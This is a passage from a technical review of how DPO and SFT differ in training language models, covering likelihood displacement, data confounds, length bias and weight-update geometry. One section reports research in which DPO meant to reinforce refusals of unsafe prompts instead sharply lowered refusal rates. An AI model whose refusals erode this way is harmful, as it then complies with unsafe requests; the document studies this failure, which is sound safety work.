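
s · (1 − π(y⁺|x) + π(y⁻|x))

This is always positive, because no probability exceeds one. In the example it equals 0.9s. Continuing training until the margin reaches ln 6, as in the earlier table, would raise the chosen answer from 0.20 to 0.40 and lower the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.03 and "other" from 0.70 to 0.57. Policy 2 has the same DPO loss, but its chosen answer became less likely, which training with independent logits could never produce. Likelihood displacement therefore depends on shared parameters, through which lowering the probability of one answer can also lower that of another.

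Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the condition for any network. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A small DPO step on a pair raises the chosen answer when

‖g⁺‖² > g⁺ · g⁻

The left side measures how much training on the chosen answer raises that answer's probability, and the right side measures how much pushing the rejected answer down lowers it. The right side can be larger only if the two answers' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. With independent logits, the difference between the two sides is the bracket in the previous formula, so the condition always holds.

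Jian and colleagues tracked both sides of the condition while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The chosen answers' log-probability rose slowly and then declined, and the difference between the two sides went from positive to negative, as the condition predicts. Jian and colleagues also claim that the rejected answer always loses at least as much probability as the chosen one, which is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. If a chosen answer's probability falls by 1 per cent from 0.4 and a rejected answer's falls by 2 per cent from 0.1, the margin widens, but the chosen answer loses 0.004 and the rejected answer only 0.002.

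In another experiment, researchers trained the model on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12, leaving out the answer that was originally most probable. The probabilities of the correct answers rose and those of the incorrect ones fell, but the probability of the omitted answer also rose. An answer that no annotator has judged can therefore gain probability even without displacement.

### Which pairs cause displacement

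Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier explanations included long answers, large datasets, limited model capacity and the preceding SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token at the start and at its lowest point.

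| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens with a different meaning that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

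When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the chosen token, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, it often went to tokens that meant the opposite of both. Models without the SFT stage gave similar results.

A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called the unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two lists. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of every token whose unembedding lies in that direction.

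An invented example shows how "Yes" can gain probability when "No" is the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one. Each token has two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for how ordinary the reply is: "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, 1). Moving the hidden embedding by that amount adds 0.5 to the score for "No" and 1.5 to the score for "Yes", and takes 0.75 from "Never". "Yes" gains the most because the subtraction largely cancels the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share. If the starting probabilities are 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", the average change in score, weighted by probability, is 0.54. The score for "No" rises by less than that, so "No" starts to lose probability. Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which raises the chosen token just as independent logits would. Displacement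 occurs when the effect through the hidden embedding is larger.

The squeezing effect moves probability to whatever is already most likely. In the analysis by Razin and colleagues, the gain depends on where a token lies relative to the pair, so an unlikely token can gain too. The single-token results favour their analysis, since the chosen token often began with a probability above 0.9 and squeezing should have raised it further.

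For longer answers, they derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). It adds up the hidden embeddings across each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. The score has the same form as the condition from Jian and colleagues, but uses hidden embeddings instead of full gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement. When they ran DPO on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs grouped by score, the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement in every model. Chosen answers rose in probability in the lowest-scoring sets and fell sharply in the highest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one, so length matters as well as content.

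The most serious result is that DPO training meant only to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, sampled two answers to each from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and labelled refusals as preferable. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70 per cent of pairs both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

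### How fast each loss removes a rejected answer

Displacement is a cost of pushing rejected answers down, so it matters what the push achieves. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, compare the methods in a model with only two possible answers and independent logits. Writing p for the probability of the rejected answer, they find that it changes at the rate

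SFT: −2η · p² · (1 − p)

DPO: −2ηβw · p · (1 − p)

where w is the DPO weight on the pair. SFT lowers the rejected answer's score only in proportion to p, and the same change in score has less effect on a small probability, so p enters twice. DPO's push on the score doesn't shrink with p directly, so p enters once.

At the first step w is 0.5, so with β at 0.1 and equal learning rates, DPO lowers the rejected answer's probability p faster than SFT only if p is below 0.05. When p is 0.5, SFT lowers it ten times as fast as DPO. The methods differ most at low probabilities because SFT slows down as p falls. With SFT, cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about ten times as many steps as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01.

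Xu and colleagues state that the rate at which DPO lowers p stays proportional to p as long as p remains above a fixed floor. Below that floor, w also falls, and the rate becomes proportional to p raised to the power 1 + β. With β at 0.1, each tenfold cut in p takes only about 1.3 times as long as the one before. With β at 1, the exponent is 2, the same as for SFT, so DPO's advantage depends on a small β.

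Xu and colleagues tested the theory on some full-sized models. With Qwen3-8B, they multiplied the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a factor between zero and one. When the factor was zero, nothing pushed the rejected answers down, and the model preferred the chosen answer in 66 per cent of held-out pairs. A factor of 0.25 was enough to raise this to about 99 per cent. They acknowledge that the two-answer model leaves out displacement, because any probability the rejected answer loses must go to the chosen one.

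### Remedies

If a quarter of the usual push against the rejected answer can be enough to separate the two answers, weakening that push is an obvious remedy. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor f slightly below one. Compared with ordinary DPO, one step then changes the chosen answer's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) times g⁺ · g⁻, the inner product of the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. For a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, this inner product was positive for 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs, so the change usually leaves the chosen answer more probable than ordinary DPO would. It also shrinks the margin between the two answers. A factor above one is risky because, with f at 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

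Another option is to add an SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, which penalises any fall in that answer's probability. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that this prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

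Filtering also changes what the model can learn from the data. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers tended to have high scores, so the filter favoured pairs with one of each. A pair of two refusals contains no information about whether to refuse. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer training signal as well as from less displacement, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

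On-policy answers should help if squeezing is the problem, because a model rarely assigns a very low probability to its own samples. The refusal experiment shows that they are not sufficient. Its pairs were on-policy, and many were similar because both answers were sampled from a model that usually refuses. DPO on answers to the same benchmark that were written by a range of other models and labelled by people raised the chosen answers' probability and did not reduce refusals. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, later extended the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on newly sampled answers, and described a related problem, "lazy likelihood displacement".

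### When displacement is harmless

A fall in the chosen answer's probability often does no visible damage. If the answer is long, even a large total fall can be small for each token, and an open-ended question has many other good answers. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction following that such a fall is often harmless there.

The DPO-Shift results support this. Yang and colleagues measured two Llama models' perplexity on held-out chosen answers. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token. It was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with f at 0.95, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.22. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored the models' own answers out of ten, the DPO model received 6.51, the DPO-Shift model 6.44, and the SFT model they started from 5.64. A fourfold difference in the probability of the chosen answers thus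 made almost no difference to the score. Models trained with other values of f scored up to 0.2 points above the DPO model, but the scores did not rise or fall steadily with f.

Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift usually beat DPO in direct comparisons. The judge in those comparisons saw the dataset's reference answer and had to reward answers close to it, which favours a method designed to keep the chosen answers likely.

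Displacement is more likely to be harmful when the chosen answer is a refusal. The lost probability can move to another refusal, but the main alternative is to comply with the request. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls whether the displacement is harmless or harmful, so developers have to sample from the model to find out which answers have become more likely.

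## How differences in data get mistaken for differences in method

SFT can't use rejected answers or preference labels, so its data never fully match DPO's, though studies comparing the two often report using the same data for both. Studies differ in which parts of the data they match, and this affects how much of a result comes from the method.

### What "the same data" can mean

| What the two runs share | What can still differ |
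|---|---|
| Prompts | Who wrote the answers, and how good they are |
| Chosen answers | Only DPO uses the rejected answers and the labels |
| Both answers in each pair | Only DPO uses the labels |
| Annotator | The annotator writes answers for SFT but only compares them for DPO |

If SFT trains only on the chosen answers, DPO processes twice as many answers because it also uses the rejected ones. Training SFT on both answers in each pair gives both methods the same text, but SFT then raises the probability of the rejected answers too.

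Using the same annotator for SFT and DPO doesn't equalise their data, because writing an answer and judging one produce different amounts of information. If GPT-4 writes a 200-token answer, SFT has a target for every token. If GPT-4 picks the better of two answers from smaller models, DPO gets one binary choice and none of GPT-4's wording.

A dataset can also suit one method better than the other. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of public preference datasets, notes that ways of selecting data for SFT may not work for DPO, which depends on the contrast within each pair. Excellent answers paired with nearly identical ones make good SFT data but poor DPO data, while mediocre answers paired with bad ones can be poor for SFT and good for DPO.

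### A weak teacher and a strong critic

Several popular open models of 2023 went through SFT on datasets with many GPT-3.5 answers, then DPO on preferences labelled by the stronger GPT-4. They improved a good deal in the second stage, which looked like a benefit of preference training. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the improvement came from using GPT-4. They call the second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but they used DPO for it. The model that writes the SFT answers is the "teacher", and the one that labels the preference pairs is the "critic".

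The experiments used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset with answers from GPT-3.5. The SFT-only runs used all of them. The runs with feedback used 10 per cent for SFT and the rest for DPO, because SFT on all the prompts had improved Llama 7B only slightly over SFT on a tenth of them. Each preference pair contained one teacher answer and one answer sampled from the SFT model, which worked better than using two samples from the SFT model. The score was the win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 AlpacaEval instructions. The critic also served as the judge, with the same prompt template.

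| SFT answers | Feedback for DPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Starting point for comparison |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | More than 10 points higher for most base models |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as or better than GPT-3.5 SFT with GPT-4 feedback, for every base model |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Little or no better than SFT alone on GPT-4 answers |

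The base models included models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. GPT-4's feedback improved Llama 7B only modestly, less than it improved the others. With Claude as both teacher and critic, SFT on all the prompts again did better than SFT followed by DPO, but this comparison used only Llama 7B.

Adding DPO to a model trained on GPT-3.5 answers changed both the training method and the strongest model that had contributed to the data. When GPT-4 contributed to the data for the models trained with and without DPO, DPO's advantage nearly disappeared.

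In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains from feedback "virtually entirely" to the weaker teacher, which is more than their experiment can establish. In the runs with a GPT-3.5 teacher, DPO gained more than ten points from GPT-4's verdicts without training on any text GPT-4 had written, so the verdicts contained useful information. SFT on GPT-4's answers produced at least as large a gain. The judge may also have influenced the result. Using the critic as judge should favour DPO, as they point out, but a judge biased towards its own style would favour SFT on its own answers.

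The near tie with GPT-4 in both roles may also be partly due to how they built the pairs. GPT-4 was comparing its own answer with one from a much smaller model and presumably preferred its own almost every time, so the labels would have added little to what SFT on GPT-4's answers already provided. The rejected answers would then mostly have come from the model being trained. Pan and colleagues found that DPO can behave much like SFT on the chosen answers in that case, although their theorem requires new samples throughout training.

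### The base model and the range of its samples

Llama 7B might have gained little because its own samples made poor preference data, or because the model could not benefit much from any preference data. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the win rates after DPO.

| Model trained | Pairs with Llama 7B samples | Pairs with Mistral 7B samples |
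|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Changing the preference pairs changed the win rate by 2.6 points for each model, while changing the model changed it by 23.5. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 2.6-point difference could be due to chance. This suggests that the base model was the main limit. The effect of the data is less clear, because under the paper's usual recipe one answer in every pair came from a teacher, and the swap would have changed only the other answer.

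They also built a toy example to explain how imitation could beat feedback. A model chooses among 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. SFT trains on 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The feedback arm fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to 500,000 pairs of the student's actions, labelled according to the true reward. The formula used in the DPO derivation then gives the best policy for the fitted reward, with β set to 0.1.

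The feedback policy improved on the student but earned less than the SFT policy, because the student had rarely tried the best actions and the labels could not favour actions missing from the pairs. A smaller β would in theory push the policy further towards high rewards, but the policy would also exploit errors in the fitted reward. If the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile, the feedback policy might earn more than the SFT policy.

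This explanation fits the comparison between SFT on GPT-4 answers and DPO on pairs with GPT-3.5 answers, where no answer in the preference data was as good as GPT-4's. It doesn't fit the runs in which GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, because every preference pair in those runs contained a GPT-4 answer.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback, where other studies had found clear gains over SFT. They suggest that people who write thousands of answers may lack the incentive or knowledge to write excellent ones, yet can still recognise and prefer detailed answers when comparing two. Human demonstrations can then be worse than the answers people prefer, which leaves room for preference training to improve the model. The costs of human and model feedback also differ, because a language model has to read both answers before choosing, which can cost more than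 generating an answer.

The models in this study are long out of date, and the effect may differ in size for newer ones, but the confound can recur in any pipeline whose DPO stage brings in a stronger model than its SFT stage.

### What separates chosen from rejected answers

DPO rewards any feature that is more common in chosen than in rejected answers, whether or not the annotators cared about it. A change that appears after DPO may therefore come from the particular preference dataset rather than from the method.

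In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) studied how models use a passage supplied with a question. In two of their three test sets, the passages contradict what a model probably learned in pre-training, so an answer counts as correct only if it follows the passage. For each feature of a passage, such as its length, they computed the probability that a randomly chosen correct case had a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A probability of 0.5 means the feature doesn't predict whether the model follows the passage.

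SFT made all four Llama and OLMo models more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. The effect of DPO varied between models. It returned Llama-3.2-1B roughly to where it had been before SFT, but made Llama-3.1-8B more sensitive to similar wording.

The two models had been trained on different preference datasets. Wangsajaya and colleagues measured the same features in the chosen and rejected halves of each dataset. They found that which half had more of a feature broadly predicted whether the model's sensitivity to it ended above or below 0.5 after DPO. If the chosen answers had more of a feature, the trained model tended to rely on passages with more of it.

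The sign of the gap between chosen and rejected answers can't explain every result. Chosen answers scored higher for similar wording in both datasets (0.158 against 0.150 for the smaller model, and 0.192 against 0.161 for the larger), yet DPO weakened one model's sensitivity to similar wording and strengthened the other's. The size of the gap may matter, since it was about four times as large in the larger model's dataset. But the models also differed in size and SFT data, and two datasets are too few to separate these causes. The pattern was less consistent on the third test set, where models verify claims.

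Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately set the difference in the data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers with a known number of bold section headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts. Before training, its answers averaged 5.9 headings.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average after training |
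|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average number of headings per answer towards three. DPO with three headings in the chosen answers raised it to 81, because the rejected answers had only two, and the model began to turn nearly every word into a heading. When the answers with two headings were the chosen ones, headings almost disappeared, and when both answers had the same number, the average barely changed. DPO pushed the model in the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected answers, far beyond anything in the data. SFT can also exceed the number in its examples, and training on answers with nine headings gave an average of 24.6.

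A researcher who ran only SFT on answers with three headings and DPO on pairs that prefer three headings to two might conclude that SFT makes answers plainer and DPO makes them more elaborate. Swapping the preference labels would reverse the conclusion about DPO.

### Answer length

Length is the best-known feature that DPO picks up in this way. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) examined two human preference datasets, Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries. The chosen answers were on average 5 per cent longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8 per cent longer in the summaries. After DPO, Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β led to longer answers.

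Under the formula that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO's optimum, a slight imbalance in the data can become a large one in the model's answers. Suppose answers are either long or short, the reference model writes each half the time, and long ones make up 52 per cent of the chosen answers and 48 per cent of the rejected. SFT on the chosen answers would bring the model's share of long answers to 52 per cent. At DPO's optimum, the share would be 58 per cent with β at 0.5, 83 per cent with β at 0.1 and 96 per cent with β at 0.05. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but the same pairs can lead to very different answer lengths depending on β.

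Some of the lengthening may come from the DPO loss itself. An answer's implicit reward adds up the changes in log-probability over all its tokens. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01, a 200-token answer gains 2 and a 100-token answer gains 1, so long answers have more influence on the margin. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) treats this as a flaw of the algorithm and corrects it by counting an equal number of tokens from each answer, which considerably reduced verbosity. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes the lengthening to both the excess of long chosen answers and the loss's sensitivity to length. Because data and method interact here, a measured increase in length can't simply be assigned to one of them.

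Park and colleagues' correction takes the chosen answer's length minus the rejected answer's, multiplies it by a constant, and adds the result to the DPO margin. A pair with a longer chosen answer then starts with part of its margin already in place, so it has less influence on training. This brought answer lengths much closer to the SFT model's. Corrected models with β at 0.05 wrote answers of about the same average length as uncorrected models with β at 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20 per cent better in dialogue and 15 per cent better in summaries. So at about the same length, the more heavily trained models still wrote better answers, as judged by GPT-4.

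Length also affects measurements of DPO's benefits, because judges tend to favour longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared the Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, first on ordinary AlpacaEval and then against reference answers of similar length.

| Tülu 2 model | Gain from DPO, ordinary test (points) | Gain from DPO, matched length (points) |
|---|---|---|
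| 7B | 4.73 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 8.33 | 6.96 |

Matching the length removed about a third of the gain for the smallest model and a sixth for the largest, but it controlled only for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) counted other superficial features in 2,500 human-labelled pairs and found that some were more common in the chosen answers. Developers usually find and correct such features one at a time, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), so an imbalance that nobody has noticed can still be mistaken for an effect of DPO.

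### Pairs of weak answers

A model can also learn something useful from the difference in quality between two answers when neither is good. Geng and colleagues call this the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" is that difference. They removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

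| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the scores because it taught the models to imitate weaker models. DPO used the same chosen answers, but only as the better answer in each pair, and the scores rose slightly.

In a second experiment, the 8B model wrote the chosen answers itself and the 3B model wrote the rejected ones. SFT on the 8B model's own answers lowered its average from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO raised it to 64.3. DPO with the chosen and rejected labels swapped lowered the average to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 points is small, but swapping the labels turned it into a loss of 0.7, so the benefit came from which answers were labelled as chosen, not from DPO training alone.

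The effect was larger with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. DPO with chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected answers from the 1.5B version raised the average to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which had answers from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. Calling the 3B Qwen model "weak" needs some qualification, because it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 31.2 for the Tülu model. Training on its answers could therefore have improved the Tülu model's mathematics directly. DPO with chosen answers from the 1.5B model and rejected answers from the 0.5B model is a clearer example. It raised the Tülu model's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 79.8, although the 1.5B model itself scored only 66.2.

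Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier, in which a model is a direction in space and better models point closer to the correct direction. In an invented example, the correct direction is (1, 0), the better teacher is (0.3, 0.95) and the worse teacher is (0.1, 0.99). Both teachers point far from the correct direction, so training a good student to imitate either would make it worse. Subtracting the worse teacher from the better one gives (0.2, −0.04), which points close to the correct direction because most of the error they share cancels.

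The teachers also make errors they don't share with each other. In a high-dimensional space, these errors are nearly always close to orthogonal to the student's own, so they seldom make the student's errors worse, and the proof relies on this. Training must also stop before the student absorbs too many of the teachers' errors. The theorem uses a simplified loss without a reference model or the weight w, so it supports the intuition but doesn't prove that DPO behaves this way in a language model.

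Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, the Tülu model's results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen answers also stopped helping much once they matched the model's own level, whereas Pan and colleagues found that the quality of chosen answers mattered more than the gap. Two pairings made the Tülu model worse than it was before DPO. Both used chosen answers from the largest Qwen model (72B parameters) and rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell during these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid good behaviour because training lowered the probability of rejected answers that were much better than its own.

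SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the Tülu model, and the 72B model's answers helped most. A comparison on the 72B-over-32B pairs would therefore favour SFT, while one on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs would favour DPO. The best DPO result with 3B answers beat SFT on 72B answers, but the Tülu model had already had SFT on strong answers, so another round may have had less to add.

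### Data rebuilt to favour SFT

If preference data favour DPO, selecting data that suit SFT should shrink DPO's lead. Song, Yun and colleagues tested this in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2026), using models that answer questions about images. Each model joins a Qwen2.5 language model to a vision encoder, a network that converts an image into a form the language model can use. After a shared first stage of training, they trained one copy with SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the pairs, using 20,000 examples for each.

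DPO scored higher than SFT on average across 16 benchmarks, and a DPO run with 3,000 examples scored higher than an SFT run with 40,000 (60.4 against 59.5). The main comparison used the same number of examples for both methods, but as Song and colleagues acknowledge, the supervision differed because only DPO used the rejected answers. The methods also needed different learning rates. The examples came from a dataset designed for preference training, which might have favoured DPO.

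Song and colleagues therefore built two further sets of 20,000 examples with short, direct answers of the kind common in SFT data. One set included only chosen answers under 60 words and excluded examples with special markers for reasoning steps. The other included only chosen answers under 30 words. The knowledge benchmarks in the last column depend more on the language model's stored knowledge than on close inspection of the image.

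| Language model | Examples | SFT | DPO | DPO's lead | DPO's lead on knowledge benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Original | 59.1 | 61.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B | Under 60 words | 59.5 | 60.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1.5B | Under 30 words | 59.3 | 60.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3B | Original | 62.3 | 63.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 3B | Under 60 words | 62.9 | 63.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3B | Under 30 words | 62.5 | 63.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

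With the shortest answers, DPO kept its average lead over SFT, but the lead shrank by more than half, and on the knowledge benchmarks the 3B model scored higher with SFT. With the 30-word limit, SFT scored only 0.2 points higher than on the original data in both models, while DPO scored 0.9 lower, so the lead shrank mostly because DPO got worse. Song and colleagues suggest that shorter answers leave less difference between the chosen and rejected ones. The check used only preference pairs, not data written for SFT.

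They also changed the data in the other direction, making up to 80 per cent of the training set examples that had more than 100 words or contained special markers. The average score after SFT fell from 62.2 to 53.2 with the 3B model, while the score after DPO stayed stable. A likely reason is that the models had been trained mostly on short answers and SFT taught them the new format, whereas DPO is unlikely to change the format when both answers in a pair share it.

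## What changes in the weights and internal activations

Several studies have compared the weight updates (ΔW) or activations of models trained with SFT and DPO, and found large differences. In two of the most relevant studies, DPO also used a tenth of SFT's learning rate, and the learning rate affects the direction of an update as well as its size.

### Measures of internal change

A researcher can treat all the numbers in a weight update as a single arrow. The arrow's length, called the norm, measures how far training moved the weights. The cosine between two arrows depends only on their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space with millions of dimensions, two random arrows are almost exactly at right angles, so unrelated updates usually have a cosine near zero.

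A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition splits an update to the matrix into components, each with an input direction it responds to, an output direction it adds to, and a strength. Researchers can compare two updates by taking the output directions of the ten strongest components from each and measuring the principal angles between the two sets. Angles near 0° mean that the sets share directions, and angles near 90° mean that they don't.

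Effective rank estimates how many components contribute substantially to an update. It is 32 if 32 components are equally strong, and close to 1 if one component dominates.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' activations instead of their weights. Using the same prompts for both models, it measures how similarly each model represents different prompts, then scores how closely the two patterns of similarity agree, with 1 meaning they match.

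### Six losses and one pool of answers

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with six different losses. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and software marked them right or wrong. SFT used both correct and incorrect solutions, a variant of SFT used only the correct ones, and DPO used pairs of solutions. Every run used LoRA at rank 32 on the attention matrices, with the same random starting values.

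| Compared with the SFT update | SFT on correct solutions only | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Smallest of ten principal angles (median) | 6.7° | 54.6° |
| Largest of ten principal angles (median) | 36° | 90° |

Leaving out the incorrect solutions barely changed the direction of the update. DPO's update was nearly at right angles to SFT's and about 13 times smaller. Its effective rank was 24.5, compared with about 16 for SFT. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern.

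DPO had the highest accuracy of the six on GSM8K, a result highlighted in the paper's abstract, but its score of 94.2 per cent was only about three questions in 1,319 above the base model's 94.0. SFT lowered the score to 87.6. DPO avoided the forgetting that SFT caused, and its update was 13 times smaller, so it had less scope to do damage. On AIME26, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model scored 16.7 per cent, SFT 6.7 and DPO 13.3. DPO's score on the same problems is 30.0 in the abstract, so these scores are too unstable to rank the methods.

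The hidden states also differed in the last third of the network, where CKA between the DPO model and two of the others fell to about 0.45. CKA between the SFT model and one trained with reward-weighted SFT stayed above 0.99. Nikolich and colleagues describe this as a collapse in DPO's late layers, but a low CKA between two trained models can't show which of them moved away from the base model. The DPO model had the smaller update and kept the base model's score, so it may have stayed near the base while the others changed more. Measuring each model's CKA with the base would show which ones moved.

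One study blended the weights of the DPO model with those of the reward-weighted model in varying proportions. The loss rose from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64 as the blend approached the DPO model, whose own loss is 8.64. The study reports a barrier, meaning a range of blends that perform worse than either model, but the losses it quotes don't show one, because none is higher than the DPO model's. The test measures how readily a model gives the final answer straight after the question, so it penalises a model that writes out long solutions first. On AIME26, the DPO model's correct solutions had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for SFT.

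### The learning rate, the data and the seed

DPO ran at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the other losses at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Matching the rates is not simple, because DPO training diverged at higher ones. Both DPO and SFT drew on one pool of solutions but trained on very different selections from it, about 1,800 pairs for DPO and about 75,000 solutions for SFT. At 32 examples a step, 1,000 steps would have taken DPO through its pairs about 18 times and SFT through less than half of its data.

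Nikolich and colleagues retrained the SFT model at several learning rates. A tenfold change in the rate tripled the size of the update and also changed its direction, with a cosine of about 0.55 between the two updates. If DPO responds to the learning rate as SFT does, the rate explains only part of the gap between the methods, because their updates differ in size by a factor of 13 and have a cosine of 0.06. The rest could come from the loss or the data. They leave a DPO comparison at a matched learning rate to future work.

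Changing only the random seed can also produce a very low cosine between weight updates. At DPO's learning rate, two SFT runs with different seeds had a cosine of 0.07, about the same as an SFT run and a DPO run. Blending the weights of the two SFT runs did not raise the loss, so they had found equivalent solutions. Their cosine was still low because LoRA starts with random values in matrix A, and these largely determine which input directions the update responds to.

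| Agreement of the strongest component | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| Two SFT runs, different seeds | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| SFT and DPO, same seed | about 0.7 | 0.11 |

Two SFT runs with different seeds respond to different inputs but add nearly the same output, whereas SFT and DPO respond to fairly similar inputs but add different outputs. The random starting values therefore can't explain the difference between SFT and DPO. This comparison is better evidence than the overall cosine similarity that SFT and DPO learned different things, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the loss rather than the learning rate and the data.

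GRPO, like DPO, can produce an update nearly orthogonal to SFT's. Its update had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with SFT's when it used the fixed pool of solutions, and 0.025 when it generated new ones during training. The paper attributes the difference to on-policy samples, but the run that generated new solutions also had a lower learning rate and fewer steps.

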